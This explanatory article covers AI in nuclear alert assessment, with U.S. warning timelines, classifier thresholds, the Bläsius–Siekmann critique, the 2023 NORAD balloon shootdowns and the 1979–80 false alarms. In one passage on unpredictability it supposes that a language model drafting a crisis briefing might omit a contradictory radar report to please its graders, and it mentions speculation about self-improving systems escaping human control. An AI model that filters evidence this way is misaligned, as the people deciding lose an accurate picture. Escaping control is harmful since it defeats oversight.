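# Artificial intelligence in the assessment of nuclear alerts, and why such systems are hard to test

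## How a nuclear alert is assessed, and what a machine would take over

A nuclear early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect and report a missile or air attack. Alert assessment is the judgement of whether a reported signal is a real attack and, if so, how large it is, where it came from and what it is aimed at. Both are part of nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces.

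Computers have long helped assess nuclear alerts. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) dates the start to the late 1950s, when the American SAGE network began matching radar tracks of aircraft and directing fighters towards incoming bombers. Machine learning is newer. It produces software that finds patterns in example data, whereas older programs follow rules that engineers wrote.

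Two German computer scientists, Karl Hans Bläsius and Jörg Siekmann, have argued since the 1980s that computers cannot make the assessment of nuclear alerts safe, and they now apply the argument to artificial intelligence. They argue partly that nobody can test such a system in a real nuclear attack. How far they are right about a given system depends on which tasks people gave it, what they could test beforehand, what it did that nobody foresaw, and whether a human could still correct it.

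### One alert, minute by minute

The United States has the fullest public record of how nuclear alerts are assessed. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a timeline for an attack by Russian land-based missiles, which take about half an hour to arrive. Bruce Blair had been a missile launch officer and spent decades studying nuclear command.

About a minute after launch, an infrared satellite picks up the heat of the rocket engines, which burn for four to seven minutes. The satellite sends its data to ground stations. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the stations send the data at once to three command centres: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command; Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

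Software then joins successive sensor readings into a track, the computed path of one object, and uses it to estimate where and when the missile will land. It also classifies the event. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that the US government released in redacted form. The instruction divides the work into detection (picking out a launch from aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites), discrimination (separating launches that threaten American interests from those that do not) and notification of the command centres. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), the system generates an alert by itself if the data cross preset limits, for instance by showing a strong heat signature or a ballistic path.

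By minute four, after about three minutes with the data, the duty teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must state their confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. According to Blair, they can answer none, medium or high. A medium or high answer starts a conference. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the conference normally works from the bottom up, with advisers trying to confirm what is happening as more senior people join, and eventually the president. If the screens show a massive surprise attack, the officer in charge would probably bring in the president immediately.

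Late in this sequence, roughly ten minutes after launch, ground radars at five sites in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain can detect the missiles in mid-flight. They matter because of a rule, called "dual phenomenology" in American documents, that physically different sensors should both register an attack before anyone believes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives infrared satellites and radar as the example. The rule is sound because sunlight that fools an infrared sensor should produce no radar echo, and a flock of birds that shows up on radar has no rocket plume for the satellites to detect.

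Saltini and colleagues write that an American alert goes out only once two independent sensor systems have detected the threat, but it is less clear what this rule prevents. In Blair's timeline, the president may already be on the line by then, on the basis of satellite data alone, and Knight-Boyle adds that the president could order a launch before the radars report. Knight-Boyle takes some timings from Blair, so the two accounts are not independent. Still, radars that need ten minutes to find a missile cannot have confirmed anything at minute four. The rule probably governs when an attack counts as confirmed within the warning system, not when leaders start talking or what a president may order. Sensor coverage is also incomplete. In the 2011 instruction that Hayes examined, a class of sensor gets the top rating, green, when it covers 75 percent of the threat area.

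The table follows Blair's minutes. The last column draws on Saltini and colleagues for the division of labour.

| Step | Minutes after a land-based launch | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared detection | about 1 | Automated |
| Tracking, classification, predicted impact | from about 1, updated later | Automated |
| Duty teams state their confidence | by 4 | Human, working from machine output |
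| Conference widens, president joins | 4 to 9 | Human |
| Briefing on threat and options | 9 to 10 | Human, assisted by software that presents options |
| Radar confirmation | 10 to 15 | Automated detection, human confirmation |
| President deliberates | 10 to 17 | Human |
| Order, authentication, transmission | 17 to 20 | Human, assisted by message software |
| Crews verify the order and fire | 20 to 27 | Human |
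| First warheads land | 27 to 30 | |

Blair's timeline covers only land-based missiles. A missile launched from a submarine near the American coast has less distance to travel, and a common rough figure for its flight time is ten to fifteen minutes. The satellite would still need about a minute to detect it, and the duty teams' report would still be due at about minute four. Radar would probably help sooner, since some of the big radars face the oceans. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, a history of the Minuteman missile crews, names coastal radars as the source of warning for this kind of attack. But if the conference and the briefing took as long as Blair allows, the president would hear the options at minute nine or ten, when the fastest missiles would already be landing. With the slowest, about five minutes would remain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit,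 puts the launch process for land-based missiles at two minutes, so the president would have at most three minutes to think.

### Why the minutes matter

A state that can absorb an attack and still retaliate does not need to decide in ten minutes. American submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack, and in Blair's scenario they start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the Russian warheads have already landed. Missiles in silos are more vulnerable because their positions are fixed and an attacker can aim at them. To avoid losing them, a state can launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after a warning system reports an attack but before the attack lands. American officials usually speak of "launch under attack", which Lewis defines in much the same way in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*

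The National Security Archive (2019) has published declassified papers on the origins of firing on warning. One, a Strategic Air Command history from 1968, favoured it as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles that might strike the silos. The policy therefore grew partly out of the kind of attack that leaves the least time to respond. It entered the American nuclear war plan under presidents Carter and Reagan.

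Estimates of the president's share of the half hour vary. Lewis allows two to three minutes at best, Blair's timeline has up to seven, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimates of under ten. The estimates differ largely because they count different things. Lewis counts the time to weigh options, while the estimate of under ten minutes includes taking in the information. By any of these estimates, there is little time to discover an error made in the first four minutes, and, as Lewis points out, a president cannot take back an order after learning that the alarm was false.

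No American system decides on a launch, but the choice of software for the early steps still matters because its output shapes every human discussion that follows. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service go further and question the option of prompt launch itself, because the time pressure could lead to an accidental nuclear war.

### Thresholds, and two ways to write a classifier

Every warning system can raise a false alarm, reporting an attack that is not happening, or miss a real attack. The system raises an alert when the evidence reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. In the instruction that Hayes analysed, Strategic Command acknowledged that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never bring it to zero.

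The threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, so the same armed forces set it differently for different weapons. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, American commanders chose what they call "assured" warning. They want reports fast and accept more false ones, since a soldier who takes cover for nothing has lost little. For an attack on North America, they demand unambiguous warning. Some of the same satellites and ground stations supply both kinds of warning. The short-range system's guard against accidental reports can be removed in a crisis, when people are readiest to believe one. Hayes writes that operators must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, but that the site commander may cut this to one in a crisis.

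Computer scientists measure the trade-off with two ratios. Recall is the share of real cases that the system finds:

recall = true alarms / (true alarms + missed attacks)

Precision is the share of its alarms that are real:

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

Precision and recall are useless for measuring how well a system recognises a nuclear attack. Nobody has ever fired a nuclear missile at a country with such a warning system, so there have been no true alarms and no missed attacks. Recall is therefore zero divided by zero, and precision has been zero since the first false alarm and will stay there unless a system correctly identifies a real attack. Launch detection can be tested, because rockets are launched often for space flights, tests and conventional wars, and crews can check afterwards how well the satellites and software did. But the step from "this is a missile"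 to "this is a nuclear attack on us" has never been tested against a real attack.

That gap affects the two kinds of software differently. In rule-based software, engineers write out the conditions. The 2011 instruction defines a missile threat in this way, as including any missile event that could threaten North America or the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast. An officer can read such a rule, dispute it and predict its result for a given track. A learned classifier contains no such rule. Engineers show it many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Its advantage is that it can pick up differences no engineer would have thought to write down. But its quality depends on the examples, and there are no real examples of nuclear attack, so training data for that class would have to come from simulations or from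 events that somebody judges to be similar.

Nobody outside government knows how much these systems already use machine learning. Saltini and colleagues infer from official statements and public documents that it will be used first for warning and decision support, for instance to combine data from different sensors faster and to tell warheads from decoys.

### The argument of Bläsius and Siekmann

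Bläsius and Siekmann (2021) give the most complete version of the argument in *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen*. Taken together with their other writing, the argument consists of five claims.

1. Data and object types multiply while time shrinks. States add sensors, and more drones, satellites and debris fill the air and near space. Hypersonic missiles, meanwhile, shorten the warning.
2. Automation follows. People cannot sort that much data that fast, so machines take over some subtasks and prepare the human decision in others.
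3. The evidence stays uncertain, vague and incomplete, for machines as much as for people.
4. Engineers can try the system only in simulation, never in the event for which they built it.
5. Humans cannot check the machine's output in the few minutes they have.

The three adjectives in the third claim, "uncertain", "vague" and "incomplete", have separate meanings, which the pair explain with everyday examples. "The owner of a car is its current user" is uncertain because it usually holds, but the owner's daughter may be driving. "A heavy car needs a lot of fuel" is vague because "heavy" and "a lot" come in degrees, so a program would have to give the statement a truth value between 0 and 1. "Birds can fly" is an assumption people make when their information is incomplete, and it is usually right but fails for ostriches. Programs can reason with all of these, but their conclusions then hold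 only with some probability, and a program cannot detect that a conclusion is false unless a contradiction turns up.

The brightness and size of a signal in a warning system are vague, and its cause is uncertain, since flocks of birds and unusual effects of sunlight or moonlight have both set off alarms. The data may also be incomplete because a manoeuvring missile avoids a sensor or an enemy jams it. Bläsius and Siekmann conclude that nobody can guarantee confirmation from several independent sources. If they are right, such confirmation, the main safeguard in the American procedure, is weakest against a capable attacker, and an officer who knows this may hesitate to dismiss an alarm just because the radar shows nothing.

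Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, also expect hypersonic weapons to cut decision time and make tracking harder. AI's effect on that time is less clear. McDonnell and colleagues list shorter decision time among its risks and longer decision time among its possible benefits. Software that delivers an earlier warning or sends out orders faster saves minutes, but governments would decide whether to give that time to the people who have to think.

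The claim that humans cannot check the system's output rests on two reasons. Bläsius and Siekmann note that automatic recognition often uses hundreds of features and that the system can seldom give a simple reason for its answer. Even if it listed the features, nobody could go through them in time. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, a short English version of the argument from the Bavarian research institute bidt, concludes that staff "can only believe what the machine delivers". This is close to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, except that here the staff have no real chance to check.

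Besides redoing the calculation, an officer can check a machine's result by asking whether it makes sense. The Soviet officer on duty during the false alarm of 1983 did this when he found an attack with only five missiles implausible. Bläsius and Siekmann compare this with a case from January 2020, when an Iranian air-defence crew that expected an American attack mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down. They think a machine might have done better there by using the size of the radar signal and perhaps the civil flight plans. Knowledge of the political situation helped the Soviet officer but misled the Iranian crew. Bläsius and Siekmann warn that people in a crisis look for a cause that connects events, and may treat a coincidence as proof that the alarm is real.

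They conclude that launch on warning is unacceptable whether a human or a machine decides, and that AI cannot fix it. They do not claim that humans judge better than machines. This makes the argument stronger and narrower than it first looks. A reader can accept all five claims and still welcome a learned classifier in a country that would never launch before an incoming strike had landed. In a country that launches on warning, removing the classifier would leave most of the danger in place.

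Bläsius restates the case in a book of February 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg* ("Artificial Intelligence and War"). *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null*, a largely favourable review by Marischka (2026), opens with the book's claim that an event whose probability stays above zero is certain to happen eventually. This is too strong mathematically. If the chance of accidental nuclear war is the same figure *p* every year, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls towards zero as *n* grows. But if the yearly chance starts at 1 percent and halves each year, it never reaches zero, and the total risk over all future time stays below 2 percent. Bläsius's conclusion therefore holds only if the yearly risk does not fall too fast. He thinks it is rising, but that is a claim about arms races and crises, and it needs separate evidence.

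### Three things people mean by "unpredictable"

Much of the worry about AI in this field comes down to unpredictable behaviour, and the phrase covers at least three different problems.

One possible failure is a wrong answer to unfamiliar input, a signal unlike anything in the data engineers used to build or train the system. If a large piece of space debris burns up over the Arctic, a classifier trained on rocket plumes, clouds and sunlight may well assign it to one of those classes with high confidence. Written rules can fail in the same way when the engineers never thought of the case. Because the fault lies in one component, testers can feed that component strange inputs, and designers can add an "unknown" class that sends the case to a person, but they will still miss the inputs that nobody imagined.

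Interactions between AI systems can also cause problems. They can produce emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole system that nobody specified and that testing its parts does not reveal. McDonnell and colleagues therefore list these interactions separately from the performance of any one system. Bläsius and Siekmann give a plausible example. In 2018 the German armed forces began a project called Preview to predict crises and wars from news, trade figures, social media and intelligence. Bläsius and Siekmann see no sign that it is linked to missile warning. But if an alarm came in, members of the emergency conference might consult a similar program, and a forecast of war would make the alarm easier to believe. Even if each program worked as designed, people could mistakenly treat the forecast as confirmation of a launch.

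The third meaning covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A classifier can only return a wrong label from a fixed list, whereas a general-purpose model works out its own steps towards a goal and may take some that nobody considered. For example, a model drafting the briefing for the conference might leave out a contradictory radar report because people gave clear summaries better marks during training, even though no sensor had failed and no label was wrong. Bläsius goes much further and discusses systems that improve themselves and escape human control. Marischka remarks that the book becomes speculative once it leaves the older, rule-based kind of AI; it does not explain how neural networks work and refers the reader to the internet for that. Evidence about AI in one of these senses does not carry over to the others. A missile battery misreading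 an aircraft is poor evidence of what a language model would do in a crisis conference, and a language model's odd behaviour in a war game is poor evidence of how a classifier would handle infrared signals.

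## More objects in the sky and the North American radar change of 2023

Bläsius and Siekmann expect an increasingly crowded sky to make the data in early-warning systems less certain. A case from February 2023 illustrates part of this claim. NORAD changed its radar settings and began to notice objects it had previously ignored. Within three days, American fighters shot down three of them, all probably harmless balloons.

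### The Chinese balloon and the filters

Glesby and Lackenbauer (2025) give the fullest chronology in *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America*. On 27 January 2023, the American military command for the Pacific told NORAD about a Chinese balloon north of the Aleutian Islands. The balloon crossed Alaska and western Canada, then drifted over Montana, where the United States has some of its nuclear missile silos. China called it a weather airship that had blown off course, but the debris contained sensors that could collect radio signals. President Biden ordered the military to shoot it down once it was over water, and an F-22 fighter did so off South Carolina on 4 February.

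The affair embarrassed NORAD because its sensors had missed four similar balloons that came near American territory in earlier years. The command learned of them from intelligence agencies. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said, "I will tell you that we did not detect those threats," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

NORAD's radars had probably received echoes from such balloons and filtered them out. Radar picks up birds, rain and clouds as well as aircraft, and the raw data can overwhelm operators, as the retired Canadian general Scott Clancy explained in PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects and decision to shoot them down*. Software therefore discards whatever does not fit the expected threats. One filter, which VanHerck called a "velocity gate", drops objects that move too slowly. FlightGlobal mentions others for size and altitude. NORAD was looking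 for bombers and missiles, so the velocity gate was likely to drop a balloon drifting with the wind.

Staff also used to discard tracks by hand. In *After dubious shootdowns, NORAD now checks with balloon hobbyist groups* (Schogol, 2024), NORAD official Steven Armstrong said that if a poor-quality track appeared along with bad weather or migrating birds, operators made a quick comparison and dismissed the track as an anomaly.

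After the Chinese balloon, NORAD loosened its radar filters, lowering a threshold in a live warning system. VanHerck said at a press briefing on 12 February that NORAD had adjusted some of the velocity gates to get a better view of smaller objects (Department of Defense, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023).

### Three shootdowns in three days

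On 10 February, an F-22 shot down an object the size of a small car off northern Alaska. On 11 February, another F-22 shot down a smaller, cylindrical object over the Yukon in Canada. Both objects were flying at about 40,000 feet, a height that airliners use.

The third object was barely detectable. On the evening of 11 February, NORAD's radar picked up a contact in Canada about 70 miles north of the border. VanHerck sent F-15s to look for it, but darkness was falling and the pilots found nothing. Then the radar operators lost the track, and NORAD called it an anomaly. Several hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but could not confirm this. An F-16 shot it down over Lake Huron on 12 February with a second missile after the first missed.

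The pilots had trouble identifying the object by eye because they were flying fast past something small that moved with the wind. Trevithick (2026), in *We Finally See The Mysterious Object Shot Down By F-16s Over Lake Huron*, quotes cockpit recordings in which one pilot "wouldn't really call it a balloon", but later a pilot decides to call it one.

VanHerck could fire on his own authority only after a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent, and he had seen neither from any of the objects. The decision therefore went to President Biden and, for the Yukon object, also to Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense, said at the briefing that the objects were shot down because they might endanger airliners and had passed near sensitive military sites. Politics may also have influenced the decision, since Biden's opponents had just spent a week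 criticizing him for letting the Chinese balloon cross the country.

In February 2023, the humans correctly judged that the objects were not an attack, so better software for telling attacks from non-attacks would have changed little. They still fired missiles at what were probably balloons, and NORAD had no way to find out whose they were. They also had hours to decide, far longer than the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg had when it shot down an American fighter in 2024.

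Biden said on 16 February that there was no evidence of a sudden rise in the number of objects in the sky. Dalton said the radar changes "may at least partly explain" the rise in detections, and VanHerck added that his staff were on heightened alert. NORAD made both changes within days, and the officials gave no before-and-after count of detections, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

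On 13 February Trudeau saw "some sort of pattern" and told reporters he had reason to believe the timing was no coincidence. In a sense he was right, but the most likely common cause was the new radar settings and the extra attention. Glesby and Lackenbauer note that he never corrected himself. Bläsius and Siekmann expect people to look for a connecting cause in a nuclear crisis, but Trudeau looked for one after military briefings and with days to think.

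### What the objects were

The best evidence concerns the object shot down over Lake Huron. In 2024, Canadian records showed that wreckage had turned up on the shore, including a module from a company that sells weather instruments, although a senior police officer was not certain that it came from the shootdown. A Canadian air force report suggested that the object may have been a weather balloon from an American station in Michigan. In May 2026 the Pentagon released an infrared video of the shootdown. Trevithick describes the object in the video as roughly spherical, with a line hanging below it, and says that it bursts as a balloon would.

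The object that the F-22 hit over the Yukon may have been a hobby balloon from a club in Illinois. The balloon was 32 inches wide and on its seventh trip around the world. It cost less than 100 dollars, while the missile cost about 400,000 dollars. The balloon's last signal came from near the south-west coast of Alaska, and the forecast put it over the Yukon. Scientific American called the evidence circumstantial, and the club said it was not enough to settle the matter.

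The Alaskan object is the least understood because searchers recovered nothing from the sea ice. Sean Kirkpatrick, former head of the Pentagon office for unidentified objects, said in April 2026 that all three were balloons. The Canadian general Chris McKenna was a little more cautious about one of them, a white balloon he attributed to "either research or a state actor".

NORAD kept its radars sensitive. VanHerck's successor, General Gregory Guillot, told Congress in 2024 that the adjustment had given the command a better view of such objects, according to the 315th Airlift Wing. What NORAD changed was the next step. Its staff now look at websites where hobbyists and other groups track their balloons. In late April 2024 they matched an unknown track to a hobby balloon and contacted the owner, who confirmed the launch, and no fighter had to take off. Armstrong put the detections at about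 a dozen hobby or weather balloons a week. (Glesby and Lackenbauer write "dozens", but they cite Schogol's article, which has the lower figure.)

NORAD could have tested this in advance. Unlike a nuclear attack, a balloon flight is easy to stage, and weather services release nearly a thousand balloons a day worldwide. NORAD could have launched some balloons itself, or run the looser filters on stored radar data and compared the results with the weather services' records. Apparently it had not done enough testing to know what to expect. Armstrong admitted that before 2023 "we had no idea the extent and the numbers".

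### How many objects there are

*Uncontrolled Re-entry Risk for Aviation and the benefits of real time information services* (Kaltenhaeuser, Freer and colleagues, 2025) reports the growth in satellite numbers since 2020. The European Space Agency publishes yearly totals for all objects that surveillance networks track in orbit, and public logs record rocket launches. Figures for drones are poorer, partly because not every reported sighting is a drone. Air University's *Top Northcom, NORAD Officer Highlights Trio of Homeland Security Concerns* reports drone detections over American bases. *Real-time situational awareness* (Skiczuk, 2026) cites the German federal police, though Skiczuk works for a company that sells airspace software.

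| Objects | Count | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Active satellites | about 2,500 | 2020 |
| Active satellites | about 10,000 | 2024 |
| All tracked objects in orbit, including debris | about 40,000 | 2025 |
| Whole satellites and rocket stages falling back to Earth | more than three a day | 2024 |
| Attempted launches into orbit | about 260 | 2024 |
| Attempted launches into orbit | more than 300 | 2025 |
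| Drone detections at 100 American military sites | 350 | 2024 |
| Drone sightings at German airports, factories and infrastructure | more than 1,000 | 2025 |
| Balloons that NORAD detects | about a dozen a week | June 2024 |
| Russian weapons fired at Ukraine in one night | about 800 drones and 13 missiles | 7 September 2025 |

Most of these numbers are rising, and the satellite figures are probably already too low. Bläsius and Siekmann are right that there are more objects in the sky. Whether this makes a nuclear attack harder to recognise depends on the kind of object and on the sensor that detects it.

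### Which objects could pass for a nuclear attack

A balloon has no engine that gives off heat like an intercontinental missile's, and the small engines of drones and cruise missiles give off far less. A thousand more of these objects would add a lot of work for the radars that watch the air, but very little for an infrared satellite looking for large rockets.

Satellites and debris mostly add to the work of space tracking. A satellite coasting along a known path has no plume and appears roughly where the US Space Force's catalogue of orbiting objects predicts. Debris that burns up is a harder case, and it is Bläsius and Siekmann's best example. It is hot and bright, and Kaltenhaeuser and colleagues write that forecasters can usually predict its path accurately only minutes ahead. In November 2022, Spain and France closed parts of their airspace because of a falling Chinese rocket stage.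 The closures delayed 645 flights, but the debris missed Europe. Still, falling debris moves across the sky and downwards, whereas a missile rises from the ground. Software that follows an object for more than a few seconds should be able to tell them apart, although a brief or partial view could be ambiguous.

Space rockets are much easier to mistake for missiles, since they use the same kind of engine and some are converted missiles. There are more than 300 launch attempts a year, so warning satellites detect a large rocket almost every day. Most of these rockets take off from known sites at announced times, which makes them easy to explain if warning crews receive the announcement. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

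Ballistic missiles in conventional wars also produce real rocket plumes. Most of these missiles burn for a shorter time than intercontinental missiles and fall well short of another continent. They are a bigger problem for a country close to the fighting, where a conventional missile and a nuclear one may look alike until they land.

Crowding in orbit also affects the radars that are supposed to confirm an attack. Some large early-warning radars track satellites as a secondary task, so more objects in orbit mean more radar tracks to match with the catalogue. Matching is usually routine, but an object that has just broken up or changed orbit may not fit any entry.

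Cruise missiles are the clearest connection between objects like drones and balloons and nuclear alerts, because they fly through the same airspace and can carry nuclear warheads. VanHerck counted them among the most acute threats to the United States, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The radar chain that guards the Arctic approaches was built during the Cold War to detect Soviet bombers. If NORAD tightens its filters to remove balloons, it risks discarding the weak echo of a cruise missile. However, most cruise missiles fly no faster than an airliner. One fired from Russian airspace would take hours to arrive, so the crew would have more time to check than with a ballistic missile.

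NORAD is also one organisation with one commander, so trouble in the air can affect how it judges a missile alarm. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in the early hours of the American war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a military team brought down small drones over what Guillot called a strategic American base. No infrared satellite would register such a drone as a missile, but officers might have found a false missile alarm easier to believe if one had come in that night.

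The claim about crowding is therefore strong for air surveillance, moderate for the radars that confirm an attack, and weak for the infrared detection that comes first. The relevant figure for infrared detection is the number of large rocket launches, which has grown much more slowly than the number of drones or satellites.

### What more events do to an alarm

A small calculation shows why ambiguous events matter even if the system handles each one very well. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a warning system meets 1,000 ambiguous events a year and wrongly flags one in 1,000 as an attack:

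false alarms per year = 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

With 10,000 events and the same error rate, there are ten false alarms a year. Now suppose that a real attack has a yearly chance of one in 1,000 and that the system detects it 99 percent of the time. It then produces 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 true alarms a year on average. The expected precision, or chance that a given alert is real, is then:

with 1,000 events: 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 1) ≈ 0.1 percent

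with 10,000 events: 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 10) ≈ 0.01 percent

If a warning system goes from one false alarm a year to ten, the share of its alerts that are real falls from about one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000, even though the system is no worse at judging a single event. A crew that sees ten false alarms a year will probably become quicker to dismiss alerts, including any real one. A false alarm is also more likely to arrive during a crisis.

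Catching every attack instead of 99 percent would barely change the two results. To get back to one false alarm a year, the error rate would have to fall to one in 10,000. A second sensor can help even more. If a radar wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 100, ten false alarms a year become one every ten years, and the chance that a confirmed alert is real rises to about 1 percent. This works only if the two sensors' errors are independent.

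The calculation also assumes that the additional events are as confusing as the old ones, which is false for most of the objects in the table. Because their orbits are known, ten thousand satellites do not add ten thousand ambiguous events. NORAD's dozen balloons a week come to about 600 a year, and each stops being ambiguous once someone identifies its owner.

### Automatic sorting and the alternatives

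The amount of data makes automatic sorting attractive. A contractor on one NORAD project told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a single data feed can produce 400 to 500 million records a day. If each person checked one record a second for eight hours, it would take about 14,000 people to get through 400 million. Many of those records are repeated readings of the same objects, but a machine still has to sort them first. A velocity gate is a very crude way to do this automatically, so the practical choice is often between a simple rule and a learned classifier.

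NORAD had started using machine learning before the balloon came. Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats it used to miss* (2021) describes Pathfinder, a tool that combines data from military, commercial and government sensors. In July 2021, VanHerck said that about 98 percent of the radar data had gone unanalysed and that NORAD could assess all of it with Pathfinder, according to Defense Daily. The tool seems to be good at finding weak signals. Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification* reports that American forces in the Middle East later used Pathfinder's algorithms to pick out drones from radar data that the normal software discards as clutter.

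Yet a year and a half after VanHerck's statement, NORAD still learned of the Chinese balloon from another command. Perhaps Pathfinder was not yet in routine use on the right radars, or it processed balloon echoes but nobody had set it to flag slow objects. In either case, the ability to assess all the data did not mean that NORAD would recognise what was in it. The Pentagon is now buying machine-learning software to sort data for missile warning as well.

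Another remedy is to add staff, who could investigate more of the events that the first filter lets through. This helps if the work consists of telephone calls and comparisons that take minutes. But people cannot read hundreds of millions of records, and in a missile attack there would be no time to consult the extra staff.

Better sensors lower the error rate for each event. VanHerck asked Congress for over-the-horizon radar, which bounces its signals off the upper atmosphere to reach far beyond the curve of the Earth and would detect aircraft and cruise missiles earlier. A data link between fighters and ground radars would be a cheaper improvement. The F-15 pilots searching on 11 February 2023 didn't have one, and with it they could have pointed their sensors at the track before it vanished.

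Launch notices, flight plans and orbit data reduce the number of ambiguous events. If such records explain nine out of ten events in the larger example, 1,000 remain and the system is back to one false alarm a year, without a learned classifier. Skiczuk writes that the German armed forces already build an air picture from Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position. A hostile operator will switch the signal off or imitate a harmless drone, so the data can only clear an object if another sensor confirms it.

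Records worked for identifying balloons. When NORAD staff found a match on a hobby website in April 2024, they could ask the owner whether it was right. A classifier might have given the same answer faster, but the staff would have had no comparable way to check it from the radar data alone.

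## The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected a spent rocket stage about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported it as a missile fired from a submarine. The Pentagon brought William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, into a conference call at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that one of three radars on the West Coast had indicated the launch "with high confidence" and predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules required the duty officer to bring Brzezinski and the defense secretary into the call, but the officer apparently held off.

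Falling debris has therefore caused a false alarm at least once, as Bläsius and Siekmann fear it could, although the sensor involved was a radar and not an infrared satellite. In the famous American alarms of the next eight months, NORAD's computers showed missiles although no sensor had detected anything.

### How often officers had to judge an alert

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated these alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes three levels of conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compare their data. The four were NORAD, Strategic Air Command (which ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon command center and a reserve center in Maryland. A threat assessment conference adds senior officers such as the chairman of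 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference adds the president.

| Conferences | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

So officers met about a possible threat to North America roughly once every four days. Only four cases went further. One was the Mount Hebo report. Another came on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The predicted impact area of one missile included part of North America. Computer faults caused the other two cases, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980.

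Computer faults are heavily over-represented among the serious conferences. NORAD told the senators that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, though nobody kept records before June 1980. About 3,850 display conferences, nearly all of them about sensor data, led to two serious conferences, and a handful of computer faults led to two more. The numbers are tiny, but a plausible reason for the difference is that officers judged odd sensor readings every day and had hardly any practice with a display that showed an attack no sensor had detected.

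### 9 November 1979: a test on the live system

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with 1,400 Soviet missiles according to the National Security Archive. The same picture went automatically to the other command posts. The picture came from a test scenario that had got into the live system. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that it was false because the scenario's designers had meant it to look like an attack.

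*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. The warning satellites and the radars that looked for submarine-launched missiles sent their data to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon both directly and through NORAD's computers. In less than a minute, officers there noticed that the direct data did not match NORAD's. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the radars were working normally and detected none. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm.

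By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war had taken off without the president. Accounts disagree about whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019) also describes a full alert. Brown told Carter in a top-secret memo that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. He had a motive to play the event down, but misleading the president would have been risky. Bomber crews did board their planes in June 1980, so later writers may have merged the two events.

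In 1979, NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of investigation that engineers could not reproduce the failure. They never established whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, repeats the popular story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

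Brown first banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress. NORAD had been testing changes on the same machines that watched for missiles. As a lasting fix, it spent 16 million dollars on a separate working copy for testing in Colorado Springs. Hart and Goldwater write that the copy began operating on 29 September 1980, after officials had rushed approvals through in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

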